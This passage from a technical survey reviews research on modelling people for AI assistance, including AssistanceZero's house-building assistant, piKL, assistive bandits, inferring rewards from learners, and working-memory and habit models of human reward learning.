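Here h is the history so far, and h′ is the history after the two imagined actions, so the imagined human action counts as evidence about the house, just as a real one would. When a simulation reaches a situation the search has not yet visited, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the program updates the average value of each action taken in that simulation. When the search ends, the program favours the action it tried most often.

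Training repeats this over many houses. After each batch of play, the program adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the rewards that followed, the true house, and the simulated person's actions. With the same cloned human model, the resulting assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's block actions from 200 to 158. Once trained, it did just as well without tree search, so the search mattered mainly for training the network. A version without memory built essentially nothing, which makes sense because most of the evidence about the house lies in the person's earlier actions.

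### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models. Two were simulated people trained by RL to build houses alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were behaviour-cloning models, and three used piKL, which combines a cloned model with search. The last six models used recordings of five people, who played 18 episodes in total. They built alone in half of the episodes, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the target.

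To measure how well each model predicted people, they used cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the recorded actions, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. A perfect forecaster scores 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about e^−1.89, or 15%. They also let each model build 1,000 houses alone to see how fast it worked. These are the results for the two RL-trained models and for the cloned and piKL models that used all the recordings:

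| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House built after 5 min | House built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. A uniform guess over 20,000 actions would have given it 1 in 20,000 (a score of about 9.9), so the PPO model must have concentrated its probability on the wrong actions. People can build a house in many orders, and a policy that has settled on one order gives almost no probability to the others, however sensible they are. The RL-trained models also worked much too fast. An assistant that practises with them has a simulated partner that nearly finishes the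 house in five minutes, when real people still have more than half of it to build.

The cloned model, by contrast, predicted individual actions best but built far less than people did. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. A cloned model is trained only on situations that people reached. After a small mistake, it may face a situation its training data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from that data. A model that has a 1% chance of going wrong on each move and cannot recover has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves without going wrong. Cross-entropy doesn't measure this compounding, because it scores each prediction in a situation that a real person reached. Carroll and colleagues saw the same problem earlier in Overcooked, where two cloned cooks would sometimes walk into each other indefinitely. They added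 a rule that made a cook move at random after three timesteps in the same place.

The cloned models also showed that the current state and the goal are not enough to predict people. Cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.40 without the person's previous action as an input, and to 2.13 without the network's longer memory. Memory can help the model capture regularities in one person's behavior and estimate the player's skill.

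### Imitation with search

The idea behind piKL comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They had noticed that cloned models of strong players are weaker than the players. The best cloned chess model they examined had learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but played clearly below their level in most types of game. Strong players look ahead, and a network that only copies moves does this poorly. Jacob and colleagues therefore added search, with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy τ. The combined policy π maximises

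$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

where the KL divergence D measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the values Q are fixed, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that the cloned probabilities multiply the exponential. In the earlier choice between two cupboards, the Boltzmann model with β = 5 predicts that the person will use the better, near one 73% of the time. If recordings show the person using the far one 90% of the time, the combined formula predicts the near one only 23% of the time, so it keeps the recorded tendency to use the far one. With a weaker penalty (β = 20), the prediction for the near one rises to 86% and the tendency largely disappears.

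Jacob and colleagues use this form of the penalty for the strategy game Diplomacy. For chess and Go, they use ordinary tree search guided by the cloned policy, which approximately solves a similar problem with the divergence measured in the opposite direction. Adding search raised accuracy in predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for their strongest chess model, and from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go. These gains are small, but some search settings also won more than 90% of games against the cloned model alone.

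Laidlaw and colleagues use the tree-search version, so they too had to choose how strongly to pull the simulated builder towards the recordings. With a weak pull, it finished 60% of the house in five minutes and had a cross-entropy of 2.28. With a strong pull, it finished 36% and had a cross-entropy of 1.91. They chose a setting in between, partly because it matched people's pace, so the close match between 44% and 42% in the table is a result of tuning, not an independent success. The builder also plans as if the assistant will do nothing. It can react to help that has already arrived, but it never builds one part first expecting the assistant to handle another.

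### From human model to assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether human models that predict people better also produce better assistants, which is not guaranteed. They trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and paired every assistant with every model for 100 episodes, measuring how much of the house was finished and how many actions the simulated person needed. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero human models did worst, and those trained with piKL models generally did best.

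This comparison favours the models built from recordings, because six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 episodes. It still shows that the assistants trained with fast, optimised builders did not work well with slower, less predictable ones.

For the remaining tests, they used the assistant that had trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings. They compared it with a baseline trained in a similar way to how developers fine-tune language models. The baseline first learned to predict builders' actions without seeing the target, then learned to copy the recorded human helper. A simulated piKL builder needed 245 block actions alone, 241 with the fine-tuned baseline, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant.

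Sixteen people then took part in a study in which each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the baseline, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in varying order, without knowing which helper they had. The AssistanceZero assistant averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for the human expert. People also needed significantly fewer block actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

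The study shows that an assistant can train entirely with a simulated person and still help real ones, even when the simulation is based on five people's play, but it does not show how much the choice of human model mattered. None of its participants worked with an assistant trained with an RL-trained stand-in. The Overcooked studies come closest to testing this, and their results are mixed. Agents trained by self-play did worse with people than agents trained with a cloned partner, but an agent trained with a varied pool of RL-trained partners did better. The evidence therefore counts much more against using a single, highly optimised stand-in than against using reinforcement learning to produce simulated people.

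All of these results also come from one game, in which participants had an unusually clear goal that never changed. They could see the target as a transparent blueprint over the game. Simulating people who are still learning what they want would require a different human model.

### Starting from competence

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, combine data and optimality in another way. A neural network normally starts with random weights, which amounts to assuming, before any training, that people act at random. Yang and colleagues argue that people are usually closer to optimal than to random. They therefore train an agent by self-play across many kitchens, copy its weights into the human model, and then train that model on human actions. Because the copied weights already encode how to make soup, the scarce human data can be used to learn how people fall short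 of optimal play.

They tested the idea on simulated people in Overcooked, using one game from each of 40 kitchens and training on half of these games. Ordinary cloning produced models that never delivered a soup in five test kitchens. Models with the new starting point earned rewards much closer to the simulated person's, but their cross-entropy was almost the same as that of the ordinary models. The ordinary models scored well mainly by overpredicting waiting, which filled about 55% of the simulated person's timesteps. Laidlaw and Dragan had noticed the same shortcut. Two human models can therefore look equally accurate by cross-entropy when only one can do the task.

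Assistants trained as best responses to the improved models earned the most in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by a small margin. Best responses to the ordinary cloned models did worse than self-play agents, reversing the 2019 ranking. Carroll and colleagues had given their cloned models a hand-designed summary of each situation and trained a separate model for each kitchen, which made learning from little data much easier. If the cloned model is poor enough, it seems safer to assume that the person is optimal.

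*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the penalty from piKL to the cooperative card game Hanabi. It draws λ at random for each simulated player, so that the training partners differ in skill but share human conventions. It then trains a best response to them that also stays close to human play.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little human data such a penalty needs. They trained driving policies by self-play for the equivalent of about 60 years, with a penalty for departing from a model cloned from human driving. When the cloned model was trained on 30 minutes of driving, the policy caused collisions in 0.7% of test scenes, compared with 2.1% for pure self-play and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. However, the car left the road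 in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play. With ten minutes of data, collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, although fewer of them were the policy's fault. The other road users were recordings that followed their original paths whatever the car did, so the figures measure how well the policy fits in with human traffic but not how drivers would respond to it.

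## Helping a person who is still learning what they want

A Boltzmann-rational person and an RL-trained stand-in for a person both know their reward function from the start, so they make mistakes only in pursuing it. Chan and colleagues study a person who is still learning their reward function, such as someone reorganising a desk by trying one layout after another. An assistant that models this learning can avoid mistaking each trial for a settled preference, and can propose a layout the person would never have tried.

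### The assistive bandit

The simplest setting in which someone learns from outcomes is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The player chooses among N arms, where arm i pays a random reward with mean μ_i, and doesn't know the means at the start. Each pull pays a reward and teaches the player about that arm, so they have to balance pulling arms that look good against trying arms they know little about.

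In the assistive version, each round t has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, h_t, based on the arms pulled so far and what each pull paid.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, a_t, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

The pair tries to keep regret low. Regret is the total shortfall compared with pulling the best arm, whose mean is μ*, in every round:

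$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\big).$$

The assistant knows only the past suggestions and which arms it has pulled. It also controls what the person experiences, because they learn only about the arms it pulls. A wrong model of the person can therefore harm both the assistant's conclusions and the person's learning.

### When following the person is enough

Suppose first that the person already knows the arms and merely slips. They suggest arm i with a fixed probability f_i, independently each round, and they suggest the best arm most often. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can then simply pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often so far. Its expected regret stays below

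$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\big(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\big)^2},$$

where the star marks the best arm, however long the game lasts. With two arms whose means differ by 0.2, and a person who suggests the better one 70% of the time, the bound is about 2.4 in total. No method that has to learn the arms from rewards can promise a finite total. On some bandits its regret must grow at least as fast as log T.

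Helping a learner is harder, but a weak condition is still enough for consistency, which means that the average regret per round falls to zero. The person has to be noisily greedy, meaning that they may make mistakes but most often suggest the arm with the highest average reward so far. The assistant again pulls the most frequently suggested arm, except in scheduled rounds, when it cycles through the arms regardless of the person's suggestions. These rounds never stop, but they become rarer. If the assistant used the square-numbered rounds, for example, they would take up 100 of the first 10,000. The forced pulls bring the person's averages close to the true means, and after that the arm they suggest most often is the best one.

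### How copying locks in a bad arm

Without the forced pulls, the same rule can fail for ever. Suppose a greedy person is choosing between two arms. The familiar arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The untried arm gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is higher by 0.2. The person first suggests the untried arm. The assistant assumes that the person knows what they like, so it pulls the arm they have suggested most often and breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion.

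With probability 0.3, the first pull pays nothing. The new arm's average is now 0, so in round 2 the person suggests the familiar arm. Each arm then has one suggestion, and the assistant breaks the tie by pulling the familiar arm. From round 3 on, the familiar arm has more suggestions, so the assistant never pulls the new arm again. The new arm's average stays at 0, and the person keeps suggesting the familiar one. They lose 0.2 in every later round. Averaged over all outcomes, the long-run loss is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 a round, and other unlucky sequences add a little more.

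Alone, this person would drop the new arm for good as soon as its failures outnumbered its successes. This happens with probability 3/7 and loses them about 0.086 a round, so the copying assistant did not create the problem. It even helps slightly, because after several suggestions of the new arm, it keeps pulling that arm for a while after the person has lost interest. It fails because it never makes the person try the new arm again, which is the one thing they need from it.

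Chan and colleagues prove that for a greedy learner and an assistant that copies the most frequent suggestion, there is a bandit on which the average regret never falls to zero. Adjusting β would not fix this. A Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes are independent, so they average out over many rounds, but a learner's mistake changes what they see next, which can make them repeat it.

### A bad learner who is easy to help

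Theory shows that better learners are not always easier to assist. The counterexample is a rule called win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS), for arms that pay either 1 or 0. The person suggests the same arm again if it has just paid 1, and otherwise switches to another at random. This is a poor way to learn: with two arms that pay with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, a person who follows the rule alone will spend 37.5% of rounds on the worse arm, however long they play.

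But each suggestion reveals the previous reward. If the person suggests the arm that the assistant just pulled, the reward was 1, and if they suggest any other arm, it was 0. The assistant can therefore use the suggestions to reconstruct every reward, rather than treating them as advice, and run the best bandit algorithm on those rewards. The pair then achieves the lowest possible regret.

Chan and colleagues also prove a general limit of this kind. If the assistant is to choose a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t), the person's suggestions up to then must carry at least

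$$(1 - f(t))\,\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and no errors, that is 3 bits. People cannot pass on what they have not experienced, so the assistant also has to make sure that they sample every arm often enough. In simulations with a range of learners, those whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm ended up with lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who randomised less were generally easier to help.

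The assistant can use win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) to infer whether the person's last pull succeeded only if it knows that the person follows this rule. If the person switches arms out of curiosity after a success, the assistant will wrongly record a failure.

### What a wrong model of learning costs

Chan and colleagues measured the cost of such errors with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn evenly from the range between 0 and 1, so someone who always pulled the best arm would earn about 40 on average. They simulated five learners and one person with nothing to learn:

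- ε-greedy suggests the arm with the best average so far 90% of the time, and a random arm otherwise.
- WSLS stays after a win and shifts after a loss.
- Thompson sampling suggests each arm as often as it is likely to be the best, given the rewards so far.
- UCL (upper credible limit) favours arms that might turn out to be good and adds some noise. Other researchers have used it as a model of how people play bandits.
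- The Gittins index is a nearly optimal way to learn.
- ε-optimal already knows the payoffs and slips as often as the ε-greedy learner.

They used reinforcement learning to train a separate neural network to assist each of the six simulated people, then paired every assistant with every person. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance, with one row for each assistant and one column for each person.

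| Assistant assumes | Person is ε-greedy | WSLS | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +0.94 | +0.33 | +1.76 | −1.09 | +0.24 |
| WSLS | −0.60 | +3.75 | +0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | +1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +2.51 | −0.77 | +1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +2.43 | −0.85 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | +0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
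| ε-optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | +1.28 | −1.50 | +1.46 |

The ε-greedy learner gained 2.13 from an assistant with the right model of it and lost 3.95 with one that assumed it already knew the rewards. That assumption left four of the five learners worse off than no help. Only UCL still gained, by 1.28, about half of what it gained with the right model. UCL is arguably the learner most like people, so the loss of 3.95 is better treated as a bad case than as a forecast of how people would fare.

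The assistant's model of how the person learns also matters. Every assistant with a wrong model of the ε-greedy learner made that learner do worse. Yet the assistant that assumed an ε-greedy person helped all four suboptimal learners. It hurt only the near-optimal Gittins learner, which did slightly worse even with the assistant trained for it. Chan and colleagues call this result intriguing and leave its cause an open question. The assistant trained with the Gittins learner hurt every learner except UCL. Carroll and colleagues' self-play cooks, which had trained only with highly skilled partners, failed in a similar way.

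For three of the learners, a wrong model beat the right one, by under 0.1 for Thompson sampling and UCL and by 0.43 for the Gittins learner. Imperfect training may be the cause, and it also explains why assisted WSLS reached a regret of 3.5 rather than the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

Assuming that a learner already knows the rewards can also make an observer's beliefs about the payoffs less accurate. Chan and colleagues computed what an observer should believe about the payoffs after five choices, once with the right model of the learner and once with this wrong assumption. They scored each belief by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true payoffs, on a scale where the belief held before any observation scores 0. For the ε-greedy learner, the right model scored 0.49 and the wrong one −0.23. The wrong model also scored below zero for Thompson sampling and UCL,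 so for three of the five learners it left the observer with less accurate beliefs than it had before watching.

In a variant of the game, the assistant moves first each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. An assistant trained with an ε-greedy learner first pulled all the arms about equally, to give the person a fair sample. It then let the person choose and watched, and finally pulled the arm they seemed to favour. An assistant trained with the ε-optimal person skipped the first stage, because that person already knows the payoffs.

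Every "human" in these experiments was a program that followed a simple bandit rule, which Chan and colleagues list among their main limitations. Their table shows how much a mismatch can hurt performance. The size of the mismatch with a real person would depend on which learning rules people actually use.

### Inferring rewards from a learner's choices

Later work has mostly studied the narrower question of what an observer can find out about a learner's rewards just by watching. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) argue that a learner can reveal more than an expert. An expert at a bandit pulls the best arm every time, so an observer can't tell how bad the others are. A learner who explores sensibly gives up quickly on a terrible arm and keeps returning to one that is nearly as good as the best. Under common bandit algorithms, an arm that is worse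 by 0.1 gets roughly four times as many pulls as one that is worse by 0.2, so the observer can use the number of pulls to estimate how much worse each arm is.

This information arrives slowly. Guo and colleagues prove that, whatever method the observer uses, its expected error about an inferior arm can be as large as

$$\frac{1}{16}\,\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\, 1\right),$$

where n_i is the number of times the learner pulls that arm. Halving this floor takes four times as many pulls. An efficient learner pulls an inferior arm a number of times that grows only with log T, so four times as many pulls means about 100 million rounds instead of 100. As with WSLS, the people who learn best tend to reveal least.

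The observer also needs to know how the person learns. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who tries arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one with the best average. This person's regret per round falls to zero, but an observer can learn from their choices only which arm had the best average, not by how much. Even when exploration depends on the rewards, an observer who doesn't know the details of the person's algorithm and relies only on how often they pulled each arm may not reach an accurate estimate with time.

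*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general impossibility result. Suppose the observer assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the person's average regret falls to zero. Someone who always picks the first option satisfies this both when only the first option is good and when all options are equally good, so no observer can tell these cases apart. The observer can still identify a good action just by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite.

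This result does not apply to the copying assistant in the lock-in example, because a greedy learner is not no-regret. An assistant that overrides people's choices may also prevent a good learner from learning well.

The observer can learn much more if the learner is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimates and those estimates approach the truth, because the observer can then infer values from how often the person chooses each option. A person with β = 5 who ends up choosing the near cupboard 73% of the time values it about ln(73/27)/5 ≈ 0.2 more than the far one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time, provided that the person keeps choosing every option often enough. The observer needs to know β, and the method only works if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If they always chose the option they preferred, the observer couldn't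 tell how much they preferred it.

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer the learner's current beliefs about the rewards rather than the true rewards, because the learner chooses based on those beliefs. Their learner chooses an arm more often the better the arm seems and the more uncertain the learner is about it. This uncertainty depends on the learner's starting assumptions and which arms it has pulled, so an observer who knows both can calculate it. The observer can then work back from the choice probabilities to how much better the learner believes one arm is than another.

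Once the learner has nearly settled on an option, a small error in the estimated choice probabilities can cause a large error in the inferred beliefs. In one version of the model with two arms and an uncertainty of 0.1 about each, choice probabilities of 60% and 61% imply believed differences of 0.051 and 0.056, while probabilities of 99% and 99.9% imply 0.47 and 0.62. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring. In practice, estimating the probabilities may be the harder part, because a person makes each choice only once and their beliefs have already changed by the next. Petriconi and colleagues tested their method only on simulated learners, as did Guo and colleagues, and the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are purely theoretical.

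Other methods handle tasks with many states but assume even more about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) gives the observer the learner's successive policies and looks for the reward function that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's behaviour, but assumes that the learner improves by small gradient steps of a known size. These assumptions are reasonable for a program but hard to justify for a person.

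Unlike an observer, a recommender system influences what the learner tries next, which makes it more like Chan and colleagues' assistant. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who rejects clearly inferior suggestions, learns from those they accept, and never reports how much they enjoyed them. The system can still find the best item, but the number of interactions it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error. Cutting that chance from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many interactions. If users reported their enjoyment, the same reduction would take only about twice as many.

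A follow-up paper, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), describes the lock-in on a larger scale. A slight bias in early recommendations gives the user a distorted idea of what they like, which distorts their feedback and biases the next recommendations. If the user misjudges the best item and turns it down, they may go on misjudging it because they haven't tried it. The paper proposes an algorithm that allows for the user making larger errors on items unlike those they have tried. Over T rounds, its regret grows roughly as T^(1/2+γ), where a larger γ means a slower learner. Halving the average loss per round takes about 4 times as many rounds at γ = 0 and 16 times as many at γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.5, the user never learns and the guarantee disappears. Yao and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data. Their model, like the others,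 keeps the person's true preferences fixed, although crowdworkers' preferences changed over time in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023).

### Tests with real people

The closest experiment with real people slightly predates the assistive bandit paper and shares two authors with it. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six-armed slot machines for 30 pulls, alone and with each of four bandit algorithms. Unlike in Chan and colleagues' game, the person named an arm, saw the program's suggestion, and then made the final choice. The program saw the rewards, so it did not need to infer them.

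People working alone had an average regret of 23. An algorithm that explores early and grows greedier towards the last pull had 22, and UCB, a standard algorithm that ignores the deadline, had 23. Yet people's regret was about 6 points lower with the deadline-aware algorithm than with UCB, and lower than either they or the algorithm had alone. People did about equally well with UCB and with a mostly greedy algorithm whose own regret was 36. An assistant's skill at the task was therefore a poor guide to how much it helped, and Chan and colleagues later found the same for the person's skill.

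The suggestions also had an unexpected effect on people's own first choices in later rounds. People switched to the program's choice in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once a game. But they took 5.4 pulls on average to reach an arm that the deadline-aware program would have suggested when they played alone, and fewer than two when its suggestions were on screen. An assistant that checks only whether people accept each suggestion would estimate that it has almost no influence on them.

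Pandya and colleagues also noticed that 21 participants explored and then settled, while 31 kept exploring at a steady rate. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the deadline-aware program. In the second, 39% did best with the mostly greedy program and 16% with the deadline-aware one. This is weak evidence that people do best with help that matches how they learn, because the researchers sorted people into groups by eye and the second group's average regret was about the same with either program.

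*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains a language model to help people who begin an open-ended task without a clear idea of what they want. In a study of 75 people writing a story, poem or essay, participants were more satisfied with the interaction and the finished text when using this model than when using the comparison models, and they spent less time. Some found its options overwhelming. Satisfaction ratings can't show whether the model correctly tracked what each writer was coming to want.

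Research on steering people's choices provides another test, because planners there also rely on a model of how people learn. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set up a task in which a person chooses between two options 100 times. Each option pays out in exactly 25 rounds, and a designer schedules the rewards to try to make one option, the target, more popular. Dan and Loewenstein first simulated a person who keeps a running estimate of each option's value and usually picks the higher one. A schedule planned with this exact model drew 64% of choices to the target. A schedule planned with a different learning model, CATIE, drew 53%, less than the 55% from a simple rule of thumb that used no model.

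The competition that followed tested such schedules on 3,521 real people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their program beat every other entry, with 69.8% of choices going to the target. The program placed the target's rewards in a regular, slowly lengthening pattern, which broke off whenever the participant tried the other option. It used no model of reward learning. The pattern had no value in itself, and following it reduced the rewards participants collected. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 on average, and the rest collected 24.6.

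The organisers instead credit quantitative models. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that these were the most successful approach, and Technion UK (2025) names CATIE as the basis of the best schedule. Both accounts can be right if the organisers ranked only schedules fixed in advance, which would exclude the pattern program because it reacted to each participant's choices. Either way, the most successful designs did not assume that people simply average their past rewards. The pattern program exploited a preference for regularity, and CATIE includes a tendency to repeat earlier choices out of inertia.

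## What experiments show about memory and habit

The simulated learners that Chan and colleagues helped all choose based on the rewards from their past choices. In CATIE, by contrast, inertia makes people repeat a choice whether or not it went well. An assistant sees the same repeated choice in both cases, so it needs some estimate of how much real people learn from reward and how much they simply repeat themselves.

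### A stored value

In the standard model of learning from reward, a person keeps one number for each action, an estimate of what it pays. After each outcome, the number moves part of the way towards the reward:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big).$$

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Someone who expects 50 points from a slot machine, wins 80 and has a learning rate of 0.3 will expect 59 next time. If they then win 20, the estimate falls to 47.3. The person uses the Boltzmann formula to choose between machines, with these estimates in place of the true values. A disappointing outcome always lowers the estimate and makes the person less likely to repeat the action.

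Psychologists call this model-free learning, because it requires no knowledge of what an action leads to. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, compare two drivers. A model-based driver knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street, and that Cedar Street is the fastest way to work. A model-free driver has only learned that turning left at this junction is good, and so keeps turning left for a while after roadworks close Cedar Street.

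That sluggishness is why many researchers treat model-free learning as the mathematical form of habit. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes habits in an older way, as links between a situation and a response that form through repetition. Reward affects how quickly a link forms, but the link contains no record of how good the outcome was. A failed attempt should therefore weaken a habit if habits are stored values, but strengthen it if they come from repetition.

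### Errors that people stop avoiding

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested these predictions with seven datasets from 594 people, including children as young as eight and patients with schizophrenia. In each trial, participants see a picture, such as a cow, and usually have about a second and a half to press one of three keys. The screen then shows whether the key was correct. Participants know that each picture has one correct key, which stays the same throughout a block of trials. Each block has two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times.

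The number of pictures matters because of working memory, the small, short-lived store for information in current use. Working memory can easily hold the answers for two pictures, and people given two are soon almost perfect. With six, they improve gradually. A value learner's progress on the cow should not depend on how many other animals are in the block, so the task can separate working memory from slower learning.

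Each picture also has two wrong keys, so Collins could examine which mistake people made. Suppose the second key is correct for the cow, and someone has already tried the first key twice and the third key never. A value learner has lowered its estimate of the first key, so if it makes another mistake, it will more often press the third. For every error, Collins counted how many times the participant had already made that error for that picture and how many times they had made the other one.

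With few pictures, people mostly avoided errors they had made before. This tendency weakened as the number of pictures grew, and with six pictures it disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, so that people favoured whichever wrong key they had already pressed more often. Random pressing doesn't explain the pattern, because enough randomness to hide the avoidance of old errors would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

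To find out what does explain it, Collins fitted models in which working memory shares control with a slower process. The memory part can learn the right key from a single success, but it fades over the following trials. The probability of pressing key a for picture s is

$$P(a \mid s) = w\,P_{\text{memory}}(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{slow}}(a \mid s), \qquad w = \rho\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{K}{n}\right),$$

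where n is the number of pictures, K is how many the person can hold, and ρ is their overall reliance on memory. For someone with ρ = 0.9 who can hold three pictures, memory makes 90% of the choices in a block of three and 45% in a block of six.

When the slow process was a value learner, the model wrongly predicted that people would still avoid their old errors with six pictures. A value learner that ignored failures altogether did not solve the problem. Memory still has some control in large blocks, and it steers people away from past errors, so the slow process has to push them back towards those errors. In the best-fitting model, it does this by strengthening whatever the person did:

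$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_r\,\big(1 - H(s,a)\big).$$

H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key. The rate α_r can be smaller after an error than after a success, which fits the older idea that reward affects how fast habits form. With a rate of 0.2 after a success and 0.1 after an error, a link of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success and to 0.55 after an error, and neither outcome ever weakens it.

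This model fit best in all six datasets with truthful feedback. In the seventh, pressing the correct key produced "correct" feedback on only 92% or 77% of trials, so the 34 participants had good reason to average their outcomes as a value learner does. A mixture of working memory and a slow process that ignores outcomes fit best there too.

### How repetition can pass for reward learning

A slow process that strengthens every action taken, rewarded or not, can't learn by itself which action is better. When Collins simulated it on a two-armed bandit, it performed at chance. But when a crude memory of each arm's last reward determined half of the choices, the slow process came to favor the better arm, much as a value learner would.

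Suppose memory leads someone to the better arm on 14 of the first 20 pulls. If both links start at zero and each pull moves the chosen arm's link a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, the link to the better arm reaches 0.77 and the other reaches 0.47. With β = 5, the slow process alone would now choose the better arm 82% of the time. It acquires this preference through repetition of the choices that memory guided, without ever registering a reward.

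An experiment with two options cannot easily reveal this, because avoiding one option is the same as choosing the other. People who learn successfully also press the rewarded button more often, so a researcher who fits a value-learning model to their choices will find a sensible learning rate and a decent fit. To tell the processes apart, Collins needed a task with two ways of being wrong. An earlier account, "habits without values", had already shown that such a process can produce good behaviour without tracking value. Collins extends that account to learning about several pictures at once and tests it against data.

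If an assistant only forecasts behaviour, confusing the two explanations does little harm as long as rewards don't change. The explanations lead to different forecasts once the old action is no longer rewarded.

### Forecasting 617,871 choices

Collins compared equations written by hand, so a value learner with an untried update rule might still have matched the data. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) addressed this possibility by using a neural network to find the rule.

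Eckstein and colleagues used data from 862 people who completed an online task with four options, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. The rewards drifted independently, so the best option changed during a block of 150 trials. Removing invalid trials left 617,871 choices. The researchers fitted every model to one group of participants and scored its predictions on different participants, where chance accuracy was 25%.

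| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best hand-written value learner | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with update rules learned by a neural network | 60.8% |
| Also lets the stored values of the other options affect each update | 65.4% |
| Also keeps a separate memory of past rewards and past actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The hand-written value learner was a strong baseline that included forgetting and a tendency to repeat the last action regardless of reward. Letting a network learn its update rules gained only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the learned rule looked much like the standard one. The update equation was therefore about as good as it could be within that structure. The model was limited by its assumption that a person remembers nothing about an option except its current value. A recurrent network can retain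 much more because it carries a set of internal numbers from one trial to the next. The version with a separate memory matched the recurrent network and was still simple enough to inspect.

A single stored value for each option does not record whether its payments are rising or falling. Suppose an option pays one person 40 points and then 60, and pays another person 80 and then 60. A value learner that starts at 50 with a learning rate of 0.5 ends at 52.5 in the first case and 62.5 in the second, so it is more likely to choose the option again after 80 and 60. People were instead more likely to stay with an option whose payments had just risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. They also chose in patterns, with long runs on one option and short periods in which they tried all four in turn. They cycled through all four options about twice as often as the value learner with freed update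 rules.

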